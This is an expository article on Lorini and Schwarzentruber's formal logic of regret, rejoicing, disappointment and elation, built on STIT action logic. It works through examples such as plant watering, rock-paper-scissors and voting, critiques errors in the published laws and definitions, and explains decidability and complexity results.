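# Lorini and Schwarzentruber's logic of regret and other counterfactual emotions

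## How the logic says that someone could have prevented an outcome

Lorini and Schwarzentruber's logic of counterfactual emotions is a formal language for stating when an agent feels regret and related emotions. A counterfactual emotion arises from comparing what happened with what might have happened. For example, a player who loses a game regrets a move after seeing that another would have won. Emiliano Lorini and François Schwarzentruber, both then at the computer science institute IRIT in Toulouse, presented the logic at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2009. A longer journal article, *A logic for reasoning about counterfactual emotions* (2011), covers disappointment as well as regret.

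In *A Logic for Reasoning about Counterfactual Emotions*, Lorini and Schwarzentruber wanted artificial agents that can reason about emotions, predict them in a human user and take them into account in conversation. The programmer of such an agent has to specify exactly when regret is appropriate, and existing logics of emotion offered little help. John-Jules Meyer and colleagues had written rules for emotions in a framework called KARO, and a system called FLAME computed how intense an emotion such as hope should be, but neither could express that an agent could have prevented something. Lorini and Schwarzentruber also wanted a language for which an algorithm can decide whether any given formula can be true. No such algorithm exists for the full logic of group action they started from, so they worked with a restricted part of it.

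That logic is STIT, short for "seeing to it that", which comes from philosophy. In the 1980s, Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed that any sentence about an action can be rewritten as "agent i sees to it that X is the case". Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu set out the theory for individual agents in a 2001 book, and John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, published the same year, covers groups. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) describes STIT as identifying an action with its result and leaving out the means. STIT can express "I bring it about that the computer is on", but not "by pushing the power button". The original models are trees of moments that branch into possible futures. Lorini and Schwarzentruber need only one moment, at which all the agents choose at once, and without time the model is very like the table of a one-shot game.

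### Choices as sets of outcomes

The authors' own example is a plant. Agents 1 and 2 look after it, and each can either water it or do nothing. One watering keeps the plant alive, two waterings drown it, and with none it dries out. There are four possible outcomes, which the paper labels w1 to w4:

| | Agent 2 waters | Agent 2 does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waters** | w2: dead | w1: alive |
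| **Agent 1 does nothing** | w3: alive | w4: dead |

The model represents a choice only as the set of outcomes that remain possible once the agent has made it. Agent 1's choice to water is the top row, {w2, w1}, and agent 2's choices are the columns. Formally, a model consists of a set W of outcomes, a list of the atomic sentences true at each outcome, and, for every group J, an equivalence relation R_J that links two outcomes when J makes the same choice in both. R_∅, the relation for the empty group, links all outcomes that are possible at the moment of choice, here all four.

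The relations must satisfy four constraints. R_J must lie inside R_∅, so no choice leads to an impossible outcome. A group's choice is the overlap of its members' choices, so when {1, 2} choose "both water", their choice is the single cell where the top row and the left column cross. The other two constraints are mainly assumptions about the world. Independence of agents requires every combination of individual choices to have at least one outcome, so no cell of the table is empty. Determinism requires all the agents' choices together to fix exactly one outcome, so no cell contains more than one.

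The assumptions of independence and determinism both have drawbacks. Herzig and colleagues illustrate the problem with independence by describing two people in front of a door too narrow for both. Each can go through if the other waits, but they cannot both go through, so the cell "both enter" would be empty. They answer that independence is plausible for choosing or trying, but less so for acting, so rows and columns are best read as attempts. Determinism requires a modeller who wants to include a coin toss to treat the coin as another agent. Horty's own version does without this assumption, as Herzig and Lorini (2009) point out in their lecture slides, *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*.

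The formula [J]χ, "group J sees to it that χ", is true at an outcome when χ is true in every outcome that J's choice there leaves possible. [∅]χ is true when χ holds in every possible outcome, and ⟨∅⟩χ when it holds in at least one. At w2 in the table, where both agents have watered, [1]dead is false because agent 1's row also contains w1, where the plant is alive. [{1, 2}]dead is true because the two choices together leave only w2. ⟨∅⟩dead is true and [∅]dead is false.

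"Sees to it" suggests more than the operator means, which is only that a choice guarantees a result, whether or not the choice made any difference. By this definition, agent 1 sees to it that two and two make four, because whatever holds in every possible outcome also holds in every outcome that agent 1 leaves possible.

### The formula for "could have prevented"

Regret needs the difference. Roughly, an agent regrets χ when it wanted the opposite and knows that it could have prevented χ. Lorini and Schwarzentruber translate the last part as follows, with AGT for the set of all agents and AGT \ J for everyone outside J:

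CHP_J χ = χ ∧ ¬[AGT \ J]χ

In words, χ is true, but the choices of the agents outside J did not by themselves guarantee it. Some possible outcome therefore has those agents choosing as they actually did and χ false. Only J's choice can account for the difference, so J had an alternative that would have made χ false with everyone else choosing as they did. Philosophers usually analyze counterfactual sentences with an "if... then" operator and a measure of which possible world is closest to the actual one. The definition uses neither and instead holds the other agents' choices fixed.

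At w2 the plant is dead because both agents watered it. The left column contains the worlds where agent 2 makes the same choice, and in one of them, w3, the plant is alive. Agent 2's choice therefore did not guarantee the death, so CHP_1 dead is true. CHP_2 dead is also true, because the top row keeps agent 1's choice the same and contains w1, where the plant is alive. At w4, where neither agent watered the plant, each could again have prevented the death, since the bottom row contains w3 and the right column contains w1.

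At w1 and w3 nobody could have prevented the plant's death, because the plant is alive. The formula also applies to good outcomes. At w1 agent 1 watered and agent 2 did not. Holding agent 2's choice fixed leaves the right column, which contains w4, and holding agent 1's choice fixed leaves the top row, which contains w2. The plant is dead in both w4 and w2, so CHP_1 ¬dead and CHP_2 ¬dead are both true at w1. The same goes for w3. In every outcome of this game, then, each agent could have prevented what happened to the plant.

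An agent who could have prevented an outcome did not necessarily see to it, and the converse also fails. At w2 either agent could have prevented the plant's death, though neither alone sees to it that the plant dies. For the converse, suppose a door has two bolts, either of which keeps it shut, and two people each slide one. Each sees to it that the door stays shut, but neither could have prevented this, because the other bolt would have held.

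Because the formula keeps everyone else's choice fixed, it also excludes prevention through other people. A foreman who could have told a worker to stop does not count as having had an alternative if stopping is the worker's own choice in the table. STIT itself restricts how one agent can influence another. Herzig and colleagues derive from the independence of agents' choices that one agent can make another see to something only if that thing was going to hold anyway, and they concede that this may seem unfortunate from a common-sense view.

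### Preventing is less than guaranteeing

The logic distinguishes "J could have prevented χ" from "J had an available choice that makes χ false whatever the others do", which it writes as ⟨∅⟩[J]¬χ. When χ is the plant's death, this formula is false for agent 1 at all four outcomes, because both rows of the table contain a dead plant. It is also false for agent 2, because both columns contain one. Only the pair can guarantee survival, by agreeing that exactly one of them will water. At w2, then, each agent could have prevented the plant's death, though neither had an action that guaranteed its survival.

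Herzig and Lorini use the same plant to separate two notions of ability from game theory. An agent has α-ability for a result if one of its choices guarantees the result whatever the others do. It has β-ability if, for each thing the others might do, it has some choice that secures the result. Each plant-keeper has β-ability but not α-ability for the plant's survival, because the right choice depends on what the other person does, and both choose at once. Herzig and Lorini also give the formula χ ∧ ¬[AGT \ J]χ another name, presenting it as a basic notion of responsibility.

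CHP is weaker than both abilities. If J could have guaranteed ¬χ and χ is nevertheless true, then J could have prevented χ, because independence ensures that J's safe choice can be combined with what the others actually chose. β-ability is also enough, because if no choice open to the outsiders guarantees χ, then the one they made does not. Neither implication holds in reverse, so CHP is a judgement made with hindsight. It can be true of an agent who could not have told at the time which choice would help. That seems right for regret, which people often feel about such cases, but less obviously right for blame.

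Whether someone could have prevented an outcome depends on what the others actually did. *Voir, savoir, faire* (Schwarzentruber 2010), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the logic, gives the example of three voters choosing between candidates A and B by majority. Suppose voters 1 and 2 vote for A and voter 3 votes for B, so A wins. If the votes of 2 and 3 are held fixed, voter 1's vote decides the result, so voter 1 could have prevented A's win. The same is true of voter 2. Voter 1 lacked even β-ability to prevent the win, because voters 2 and 3 could both have voted for A, but CHP depends only on the votes they actually cast.

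A unanimous vote illustrates the formula's limit. Suppose A wins by three votes to none. Any two of those votes already give A a majority, so no single voter could have prevented the result, and CHP_i Awin is false for each voter i. Any two voters together could have prevented it. If only voter 3's vote for A is held fixed, voters 1 and 2 could both choose B and make B win, so CHP_{1,2} Awin is true.

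On this definition, no individual could have prevented A from winning the unanimous vote. Schwarzentruber accepts this result but notes that one would still like to call each voter partly responsible. The thesis cites a measure by Chockler and Halpern, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation needed before the result depends on that voter. In the unanimous vote, one other voter has to switch first, so each voter's degree is 1/2. In the two-to-one vote, no change is needed, so voters 1 and 2 each have degree 1. CHP covers only voters whose degree is 1. This may matter little for individual regret, since a voter in a landslide has little reason to think "if only I had voted differently", but it matters more for guilt over what a group did together.

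### Why other logics of action have no such formula

By 2009 computer scientists had several logics for reasoning about groups of agents, so Lorini and Schwarzentruber had to explain why they did not use a better-known one. Marc Pauly's Coalition Logic has formulas that mean "coalition J can ensure χ at the next step, whatever the others do". Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues, extends this to strategies over many steps. Both logics describe what agents can do but have no formula for what they are actually doing. CHP needs such a formula because its truth depends on whether the outsiders' actual choice guaranteed the result.

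Both elections start from the same situation, so each coalition can force the same outcomes in both, and A wins both. A language that can mention only the winner and the powers of coalitions therefore cannot distinguish a two-to-one win from a unanimous one. Yet "voter 1 could have prevented A's win" is true when A wins two to one and false when the vote is unanimous. As Schwarzentruber puts it, Coalition Logic can express that the agents outside J have no joint strategy that forces χ, but not that their current choice does not force it.

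Lorini and Schwarzentruber rely on a 2006 proof by Jan Broersen, Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard that STIT is more expressive than Coalition Logic and ATL. Their statement of the result omits a qualification made in the thesis, that STIT must be extended with strategies to be more expressive than ATL. Herzig and Lorini also show that Coalition Logic has no natural translation into STIT unless STIT has an operator for "at the next step". In Coalition Logic, "χ will hold next, and after that J can make it false" is consistent. Without time, it becomes "χ holds in every possible outcome, and J can make χ false", which is a contradiction. The timeless logic of the 2009 paper and Coalition Logic can therefore each express something the other cannot.

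Dynamic logic fails for a different reason. Computer scientists designed it for reasoning about programs, and its basic formula means "after every execution of action a, χ is true". Schwarzentruber observes that the standard version mentions no agents, as if the only agent were the computer running the program. It therefore cannot hold some people's choices fixed while varying others'. KARO, which Meyer and colleagues built on dynamic logic, has the same limit. The objection does not apply to every variant of dynamic logic, since Herzig and colleagues list some that represent actual actions alongside possible ones.

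### Three printed laws, two of them wrong

The 2009 paper lists three general laws for the new operator, for groups J1 and J2 with J1 ⊆ J2:

1. (CHP_J1 χ1 ∨ CHP_J1 χ2) ↔ CHP_J1 (χ1 ∨ χ2)
2. CHP_J1 χ → CHP_J2 χ
3. CHP_J1 (χ1 ∧ χ2) → (CHP_J1 χ1 ∧ CHP_J1 χ2)

Law 2, monotonicity, is correct, and it is the one the authors prove. If J2 is the larger group, fewer people stand outside it, so their choices still allow every outcome that was possible with the smaller group, including any in which χ is false. The largest group, all the agents together, could have prevented anything that is true but not true in every possible outcome. The law also allows a group to include members who add nothing to its power to prevent the outcome. In the two-to-one election, voter 1 could have prevented A's win, and therefore so could the group of voters 1 and 3, although voter 3 voted for B. Knowing that a group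 could have prevented an outcome therefore tells us little about any particular member.

Law 1 fails from left to right. Let χ1 = p and χ2 = ¬p. At w2, agent 1 could have prevented the plant from being dead. Law 1 would then imply that agent 1 could have prevented "the plant is dead or not dead", which nobody can prevent. The direction from right to left holds. If J could have prevented "χ1 or χ2", then at least one of the two is true now, and J had an alternative on which both are false. J could therefore have prevented whichever is true now.

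Law 3 fails when χ2 is a tautology, written ⊤. At w2 agent 1 could have prevented "dead and ⊤", which is equivalent to "dead", but could not have prevented ⊤. Similarly, agent 1 could have prevented "the plant is dead and today is Tuesday", but could not have prevented today from being Tuesday. CHP_J (χ1 ∧ χ2) does imply that J could have prevented at least one of χ1 and χ2, because the conjunction is false on J's alternative, so at least one of its parts must be false there.

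Either law, as printed, would make the operator useless, because it would imply that no group could ever have prevented anything. From CHP_J p, law 1 gives CHP_J (p ∨ ¬p) and law 3 gives CHP_J ⊤, and both formulas are false everywhere. Nothing else in the paper depends on these two laws. The definition of regret uses the CHP formula directly, and the computational results concern the language as a whole.

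Schwarzentruber's thesis, from December 2010, corrects both laws. It keeps only the valid direction of law 1 and reverses law 3, so that if J could have prevented χ1 and could have prevented χ2, then J could have prevented their conjunction. The new law 3 is valid, but its premise is stronger than necessary, since it is enough that J could have prevented one of them while the other is true. The thesis also adds the principle that nobody could have prevented a tautology or a contradiction, which would have had disastrous consequences if combined with the 2009 versions of laws 1 and 3. The sentence that paraphrases the new law 1 still has the implication in the wrong direction.

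## Regret, rejoicing, disappointment and elation as formulas

An agent who could have prevented something does not necessarily regret it, because the agent may not mind what happened or may not know that it had an alternative. Lorini and Schwarzentruber drew their idea of what else regret requires from psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. According to Kahneman and Miller's norm theory (1986), an outcome itself prompts people to imagine alternatives, and they then judge the outcome against them. Someone who wins a small lottery prize is more pleased if they imagine having won nothing than if they imagine having won the big prize.

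### Two ways to undo a bad outcome

In the 1980s the economists David Bell, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden traced regret and disappointment to different comparisons. Regret compares the outcome with what another action would have brought. Disappointment compares it with what the same action would have brought if the world had turned out differently. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (1998), in *Emotional Reactions to the Outcomes of Decisions*, illustrate this with a choice between two actions, whose payoffs depend on which of four equally likely states of the world occurs:

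| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Action A** | $100 | $50 | $25 | $0 |
| **Action B** | $0 | $100 | $50 | $25 |

Someone who chose A regrets it in S2, because B would have paid twice as much. Someone who chose B does not regret it in S4, because A would have paid nothing. That person is still disappointed, because B would have paid more in two of the other three states.

Zeelenberg and colleagues tested whether people make these two comparisons. They asked 130 students at the University of Amsterdam to describe an event from their own lives, half of them one that had caused intense regret and the other half one that had caused intense disappointment. Each student then had to imagine four ways of undoing the event. Those who had described a regret mostly changed their own actions, while those who had described a disappointment mostly changed something about the situation.

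That study shows only that the emotion and the comparison go together, so in two further experiments the researchers told participants which comparison to make and measured the emotion. In the first, fifty participants read a story in which something bad happens to a person. Those who had to mentally undo the event by changing the person's actions reported more regret than disappointment, and those who had to change the situation reported the reverse. The last experiment, with 140 participants, gave the same result with a different story. Each participant rated only one of the two emotions, so the difference cannot have come from seeing both scales side by side.

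The two comparisons are easy to translate into STIT if the state of the world counts as another agent's choice. CHP_i keeps everyone else's choice fixed and varies agent i's, so it compares the payoffs within one column of the table. Disappointment requires a comparison within one row. The translation makes the psychology stricter, because it turns a tendency to change one's own actions into a necessary condition for regret.

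### What an agent knows and what it wants

The logic defines knowledge in the standard way. K_i φ is true at an outcome if φ is true at every outcome that agent i cannot tell apart from it. The actual outcome is always one of these, so whatever an agent knows is true.

For preferences, Lorini and Schwarzentruber avoid the special operators for desires and goals in other logics, which they think would complicate the system. They give each agent i an atomic sentence good_i, and the modeller decides at which outcomes it is true. Two definitions build on it:

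GOOD_i χ = [∅](good_i → χ)

DES_i χ = K_i GOOD_i χ

In words, χ is good for i if χ is true in every possible outcome that is good for i, and χ is desirable for i if i knows this. "Good" is used loosely here, because GOOD_i χ makes χ necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient. For example, sitting down at the board is "good" for a chess player who wants to win, even in games the player loses.

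The two emotions of the 2009 paper combine desirability with knowledge of an alternative:

REGRET_i χ = DES_i ¬χ ∧ K_i CHP_i χ

REJOICE_i χ = DES_i χ ∧ K_i CHP_i χ

Agent i regrets χ if the opposite of χ is desirable for i and i knows that it could have prevented χ (CHP_i χ). Agent i rejoices over χ if χ is desirable for i and i knows that it could have prevented χ. Since CHP_i χ includes χ, both formulas imply that i knows that χ is true.

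The paper's example is rock-paper-scissors, except that a tie counts as a loss for both players. An outcome is good for a player exactly when that player wins, and both players can see what happened. If player 1 plays rock and player 2 plays paper, player 1 loses. Scissors would have beaten paper, so player 1 regrets not having won. If player 2 plays scissors instead, player 1 wins with rock and would have lost with either other move, so player 1 rejoices.

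The same reasoning covers all nine outcomes. Exactly one of a player's three moves wins against any given move by the opponent. So a player who lost or tied could have won with a different move, and a player who won would not have won with either of the other two. Every winner therefore rejoices, while every loser and both players in a tie feel regret.

A small change in what counts as good changes the result. Suppose a tie counts as neither a win nor a defeat, and a player finds every outcome good except a defeat. If both players choose rock, player 1 now rejoices over not having lost, because scissors would have lost. A winner also rejoices over not having lost. Winning itself is no longer desirable for player 1, since some good outcomes do not include it.

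### When the others could have prevented it

The 2011 article adds disappointment and elation. Azimipour and Naumov (2021), in *If You're Happy, Then You Know It*, summarize its definitions in words. An agent is elated about something if it is desirable, the agent knows it to be true, and the agent knows that the others could have prevented it. For disappointment, the thing is undesirable and the rest stays the same. Schwarzentruber had written matching formulas in the thesis of 2010:

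DISAPPOINTMENT_i χ = DES_i ¬χ ∧ K_i CHP_{AGT \ {i}} χ

ELATION_i χ = DES_i χ ∧ K_i CHP_{AGT \ {i}} χ

For disappointment, the group that could have prevented χ is everyone except i. Only i's choice stays fixed, so CHP_{AGT \ {i}} χ is equivalent to χ ∧ ¬[i]χ. An agent is disappointed when it knows that something unwanted is true and that its own choice did not guarantee it.

In rock-paper-scissors the loser is always disappointed as well as regretful, because the opponent could also have played a losing move. To separate the two emotions, Schwarzentruber describes two people who have agreed to meet for dinner at a restaurant. Each can go or stay at home, and agent 1 wants the dinner. If agent 1 goes and agent 2 does not, agent 1 is disappointed but has nothing to regret, since staying at home would not have produced a dinner either. Applying the definitions to the other outcomes, and assuming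 that agent 1 learns what agent 2 did, gives the following emotions for agent 1:

| | Agent 2 goes | Agent 2 stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes** | rejoicing and elation | disappointment |
| **Agent 1 stays at home** | regret | neither regret nor disappointment |

In the last cell, agent 1 wanted the dinner and did not get it, but neither person could have made it happen alone while the other stayed home. They could have prevented the failure only by acting together, and none of the four emotions covers what the two could have done jointly.

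The formula for disappointment is true here only on the assumption that agent 1 learns that agent 2 has stayed at home. Schwarzentruber's own diagram of the example leaves each agent uncertain about the other's choice, so agent 1, who has gone to the restaurant, would still consider it possible that agent 2 is coming. Agent 1 would then not know that the dinner has failed, and the formula would be false, although the thesis describes it as true.

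A logic of emotions therefore also needs a way to describe agents learning things. The thesis lists this as future work, and Lorini and Schwarzentruber's 2011 article begins to address it. For an example about intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that teach, the article adds public announcement operators, which express what is true after everyone has learned some fact together. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has lost but not yet seen the result could come to regret the loss once the result is announced.

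Disappointment in this sense differs from the everyday emotion in two ways. It requires other agents, so someone disappointed by rain on a wedding day fits the definition only if the modeller treats the weather as an agent. It also does not require the disappointed person to have expected better. By the formula, someone who was sure all along that agent 2 would not come to dinner is as disappointed as someone who expected agent 2 to come. Schwarzentruber cites the psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who holds that people are disappointed only if they had believed things would go well, and admits that the formula leaves this out. Zeelenberg and colleagues found that people rate disappointing events as more unexpected than regretted ones.

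### Two cases that the definitions get wrong

GOOD_i χ expresses only a necessary condition, so the definition of regret gives the wrong result in simple cases. The two examples below are not from Lorini and Schwarzentruber.

Suppose I can buy a lottery ticket or not, and the draw, treated as a second agent, either picks my number or does not. The only good outcome for me is buying the ticket and winning. I did not buy it, and I learn that it would have lost. Buying is desirable for me because every good outcome includes it, and I know that I could have bought the ticket. These facts satisfy both parts of the definition, so I regret not buying the ticket, even though no choice of mine would have made things better.

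The definition does better when χ is "I did not win". With the draw fixed, I could not have won, so I do not regret that. The error arises because whatever a desirable end requires is also desirable in this logic. Under one law in the 2009 paper, if χ1 and "χ1 implies χ2" are both desirable, then χ2 is desirable. Winning is desirable and requires buying, so buying is desirable even when it cannot lead to a win.

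Rejoicing has the same problem in reverse. If I do buy the losing ticket, I rejoice over having bought it, because buying is desirable and I could have refrained.

The second case is a choice with no good outcome. Suppose a manager has to close one of two factories, finds both closures terrible, and closes the northern one. Since good_i is true nowhere, "every good outcome includes χ" is vacuously true for any χ, so closing the northern factory and not closing it are both desirable. The manager could have prevented the closure by closing the other factory, and therefore both regrets and rejoices over the same fact. This can happen only when the agent knows that no outcome is good, because no good outcome can include both χ and ¬χ.

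The 2011 article probably does not rule out either case. Schwarzentruber's thesis, written between the two papers, repeats the definitions of GOOD and DES unchanged, and Azimipour and Naumov mention no further condition when they summarize the article. One remedy would be to require for regret that the agent also know a good outcome was possible given everyone else's choices. In symbols this is K_i ⟨AGT \ {i}⟩good_i, where the angle brackets mean "in at least one outcome that those agents' choices leave possible". For rejoicing, the corresponding addition is K_i good_i. The two additions rule out both cases without changing the results for the original rock-paper-scissors game.

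In Azimipour and Naumov's logic, agent a is happy about φ if a knows φ, φ is false in some outcome, and a prefers every outcome in which φ is true to every outcome in which it is false. In their example, Sanaz, Pavel and Omar each hold one of three lottery tickets, exactly one of which wins, and each cares only about winning. When Sanaz wins, she is happy about that but not about Pavel's losing, because Pavel also loses if Omar wins, and she doesn't prefer that outcome to the one in which Pavel wins. Under Lorini and Schwarzentruber's definition, by contrast, Pavel's losing is desirable for Sanaz, since he loses in the one outcome that is good for her.

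The stricter comparison also has a drawback. With payoffs of $0, $50 and $100, an agent who gets $50 is not happy about having received exactly $50, because $100 would have been better. The condition that φ must be false somewhere rules out happiness about 2 + 2 = 4. Arithmetical truths are desirable by Lorini and Schwarzentruber's definition, but their four emotions do not need this condition, since nobody could have prevented such a truth.

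### No degrees, no mistakes and no surprises

The four emotions are either present or absent. Schwarzentruber leaves their intensity to future work, but the lack of degrees affects when regret occurs. In the payoff table, someone who chose A receives $50 in S2. If only $100 counts as good, this person regrets getting less, as the economists' theory predicts. If $50 also counts as good, the person feels no regret, because the definition rules out regret in a good outcome.

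Intensity also depends on factors missing from the models. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues found that people felt more regret when the experimenters drew attention to some of the options, and less intense regret when the highlighted set was larger. STIT models treat all available choices alike. The logic also cannot distinguish regret over acting from regret over not acting. Schwarzentruber gives an example from Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which one investor keeps shares in company A and another switches to them, and both would have done better with company B. STIT represents both keeping the shares and switching to them simply as choices.

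The formula K_i CHP_i χ requires agent i to know that some other choice would have helped, but not which one. Suppose player 1 plays rock, hears only "you didn't win", and cannot tell whether player 2 played rock or paper. Paper would have won in the first case and scissors in the second. Player 1 knows that one of them would have worked, so the formula for regret is true. That seems right to me as an account of wishing one had played something else. It does not cover the more specific thought "I should have played scissors", and a program that used the formula to give advice would also need to know which choice would have worked.

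In another respect the definition is too strict, because K_i stands for knowledge and people can regret things by mistake. A driver in a traffic jam may regret their choice of road because they wrongly believe that the other road was clear, but the formula is false of that driver. Azimipour and Naumov point out that Carole Adam, Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin defined joy and distress in terms of belief, which allows for such errors. The properties of K_i also mean that an agent always knows whether it regrets something and what it finds desirable.

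### Regret over what nobody could have changed

A philosopher may object to requiring that the agent had an alternative. Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, defines regret as discomfort at how things are or will be, when something one values makes them seem worse than they might have been. On this view, people can regret that the dinosaurs died out or that humans are mortal, even though they could not have changed either fact.

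The two accounts agree more than this suggests, because neither requires a mistake for regret. Richardson discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who hits a child despite driving perfectly safely. Under the formula, the driver could have prevented the injury if the driver could have taken another road and the child would then have been unharmed, with everyone else acting as they did.

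Accounts of regret differ on whether people who are content with their choice can feel it. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher who once considered becoming a doctor or a poet, does not think either life would have been better, but he feels a sense of loss about them. He hesitates to call this regret, while Richardson thinks it is, at least in part. If Setiya's actual life counts as good, the formula rules out regret about it.

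The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argues, against Richardson, that regret exists to make people change how they act, which it cannot do if they had no part in what happened. He adds that without this limit, a historian today would have as much standing to regret the Munich agreement of 1938 as Neville Chamberlain, who signed it. Richardson replies that people often feel terrible and change nothing, and that regret fits only someone who values something the event affected. I find the reply to the Munich example convincing, but it doesn't explain why Chamberlain's regret would differ from that of a Polish citizen who lost just as much.

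The logic's definition captures that difference, since only Chamberlain could have refused to sign. Richardson's account can capture it too, because it allows narrower kinds of regret within the broad one, and REGRET_i could define one of those. Psychological experiments are poor evidence that this is the only kind of regret. Richardson cites the psychologist Janet Landman, who observed that researchers often assume regret is about one's own actions, and so ask questions that "I regret that people die" could not answer.

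## Which restrictions make the logic decidable, and at what cost

A program can find out who feels regret in rock-paper-scissors by checking the nine outcomes. General questions about the emotions are harder because they concern every possible game. For example, regret over χ can occur without disappointment over χ exactly when REGRET_1 χ ∧ ¬DISAPPOINTMENT_1 χ is satisfiable, meaning true at some outcome of some model. The restaurant example shows that it is satisfiable, since an agent who stayed at home while the other went to dinner feels regret without disappointment. The satisfiability problem is to decide, for any given formula, whether it is satisfiable.

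Computer scientists classify such problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the formula's length. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the formula's length. It is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the proof and the check may be exponentially long. Each of these classes contains the one before it, and a problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in it.

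### Why three agents make the full logic undecidable

Satisfiability is decidable if formulas can mention individual agents but not groups. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, proved that it is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more. But expressing "could have prevented" requires groups when there are three or more agents. With three, for example, CHP_1 χ is χ ∧ ¬[{2, 3}]χ.

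Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, showed that groups change the picture completely. Their proof uses an equivalence that holds for any two groups:

[J1 ∩ J2]φ ↔ [J1][J2]φ

In the election with three voters, the formula [{2, 3}][{1, 3}]φ is equivalent to [3]φ. The outer operator keeps the votes of 2 and 3 fixed and varies voter 1's. The inner one then keeps the votes of 1 and 3 fixed and varies voter 2's. Together they reach every outcome in which voter 3 votes as before, because independence of agents guarantees that the intermediate outcome exists. By repeating this step, one can rewrite every group operator except [AGT] as a chain of operators that each leave out a single agent.

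Such chains are familiar from the product logic S5^n, whose models are n-dimensional grids. There, □_i φ means that φ is true at every point that differs from the present one at most in coordinate i. If coordinate i is agent i's choice, then □_i φ is the same as [AGT \ {i}]φ. An algorithm that decided satisfiability for group STIT would therefore also decide it for S5^n. No such algorithm exists for S5^n when n is three or more, so group STIT is undecidable with three or more agents. It remains undecidable without determinism, because a formula can itself require that all the agents' choices together settle every atomic sentence it mentions.

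Agi Kurucz had found a satisfiable formula of S5^3, with only four atomic sentences, that is true only in infinite models. In *STIT is dangerously undecidable* (2014), Schwarzentruber and Semmling pointed out that, by this same correspondence, some satisfiable group STIT formulas also have only infinite models. A search through all finite games would therefore never find a model for them.

Expressing individual regret requires the operators used in the undecidability proof. In the notation of S5^n, CHP_i χ is χ ∧ ¬□_i χ, so Lorini and Schwarzentruber could not remove these operators without losing regret. This problem does not arise in two-player games, because CHP_1 χ is then χ ∧ ¬[2]χ, which contains only an individual agent's operator. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) gives proof-search procedures for individual STIT that could handle such formulas.

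The correspondence also implies that group STIT is not finitely axiomatizable, meaning that no finite set of axiom schemas is enough to derive all its valid formulas by modus ponens and necessitation. Herzig and Schwarzentruber show that deleting every [AGT] from such a set would leave a finite axiomatization of S5^n, and none exists for n ≥ 3.

Group STIT with determinism differs from S5^n only in notation, and Yde Venema published a complete system for S5^n in 1998, using one extra, nonstandard rule. Lorini and Schwarzentruber's 2009 claim that no axiomatization exists was therefore too strong. A program could use Venema's system to list the valid formulas one after another. It would eventually reach any valid general law about what groups could have prevented, but it might search forever if a proposed law is false.

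### A language without nested choices

Lorini and Schwarzentruber kept all the groups and restricted the nesting of operators. Their fragment dfSTIT has three layers, and each line below lists the ways to build a formula of one layer:

χ ::= ⊥ | p | χ ∧ χ | ¬χ

ψ ::= [J]χ | ψ ∧ ψ

φ ::= χ | ψ | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | ⟨∅⟩ψ

Here p is any atomic sentence, ⊥ is a contradiction and J is any non-empty group. The χ formulas are ordinary propositional formulas, such as "the plant is dead". A ψ formula is either [J]χ, which means that J sees to it that χ, or a conjunction of such formulas. The φ formulas can be χ formulas, ψ formulas, formulas of the form ⟨∅⟩ψ, which mean that ψ is possible, or negations and combinations of these. Since [J] applies only to propositional formulas, the fragment excludes [1][2]p and so does not contain the chains on which the undecidability proof depends.

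CHP_J χ, defined as χ ∧ ¬[AGT \ J]χ, fits this grammar if χ is propositional, because it contains only one see-to-it formula, whose negation belongs to the top layer. The definition of what is good for an agent, GOOD_i χ = [∅](good_i → χ), must be rewritten to fit, because J must be non-empty. Determinism makes [AGT]χ equivalent to χ, so [∅]χ can be written as ¬⟨∅⟩[AGT]¬χ. GOOD_i χ then becomes ¬⟨∅⟩[AGT](good_i ∧ ¬χ), which the grammar allows. The same rewriting works for CHP_AGT χ, where AGT \ J is empty.

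The algorithms rely on determinism, but they can also handle the non-deterministic logic. Schwarzentruber and Semmling translate its formulas into the deterministic logic by adding the same extra agent to every group in the formula. That agent's choice determines whatever the other agents' choices leave open.

The fragment also includes both notions of ability, since α-ability is ⟨∅⟩[J]χ and β-ability is ¬⟨∅⟩[AGT \ J]¬χ. Once the language has knowledge operators, it also includes K_i ⟨AGT \ {i}⟩good_i, the extra condition that would repair the definition of regret, so that repair would preserve decidability.

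### Why small models are enough

Lorini and Schwarzentruber proved that satisfiability for dfSTIT is NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard because dfSTIT contains propositional logic, whose satisfiability problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because every satisfiable dfSTIT formula has a model of polynomial size, so an algorithm can guess such a model and check the formula in it.

To find the small model, Lorini and Schwarzentruber adapt a method that Richard Ladner used for other modal logics in 1977. It starts from any model of the formula, even an infinite one, and selects the outcomes needed to make the formula true. For example, Awin ∧ ¬[{2, 3}]Awin means that A wins and voter 1 could have prevented it. The election has eight outcomes, but only two are needed: the actual one, and one in which voters 2 and 3 vote as before and A loses. A model in which voter 1 has two choices and the others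 have one each is therefore enough.

Removing outcomes cannot make a true formula [J]χ false, since χ then has to hold in fewer outcomes. But it can make a denial of ability false, such as ¬⟨∅⟩[1]p, which stays true only if every choice that agent 1 keeps still leaves open some outcome in which p is false. If the language allowed unlimited nesting, each selected outcome could require further outcomes, and the selection might never end.

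### Adding knowledge

The extended fragment, dfKSTIT, adds K_i φ to the top layer, so an agent can know anything that the language can express, including what another agent knows. With one agent, satisfiability remains NP-complete. Determinism makes [1]χ equivalent to χ, so the only modal operators left are [∅] and K_1. Since K_1 cannot appear inside [∅], the proof by selecting outcomes works again.

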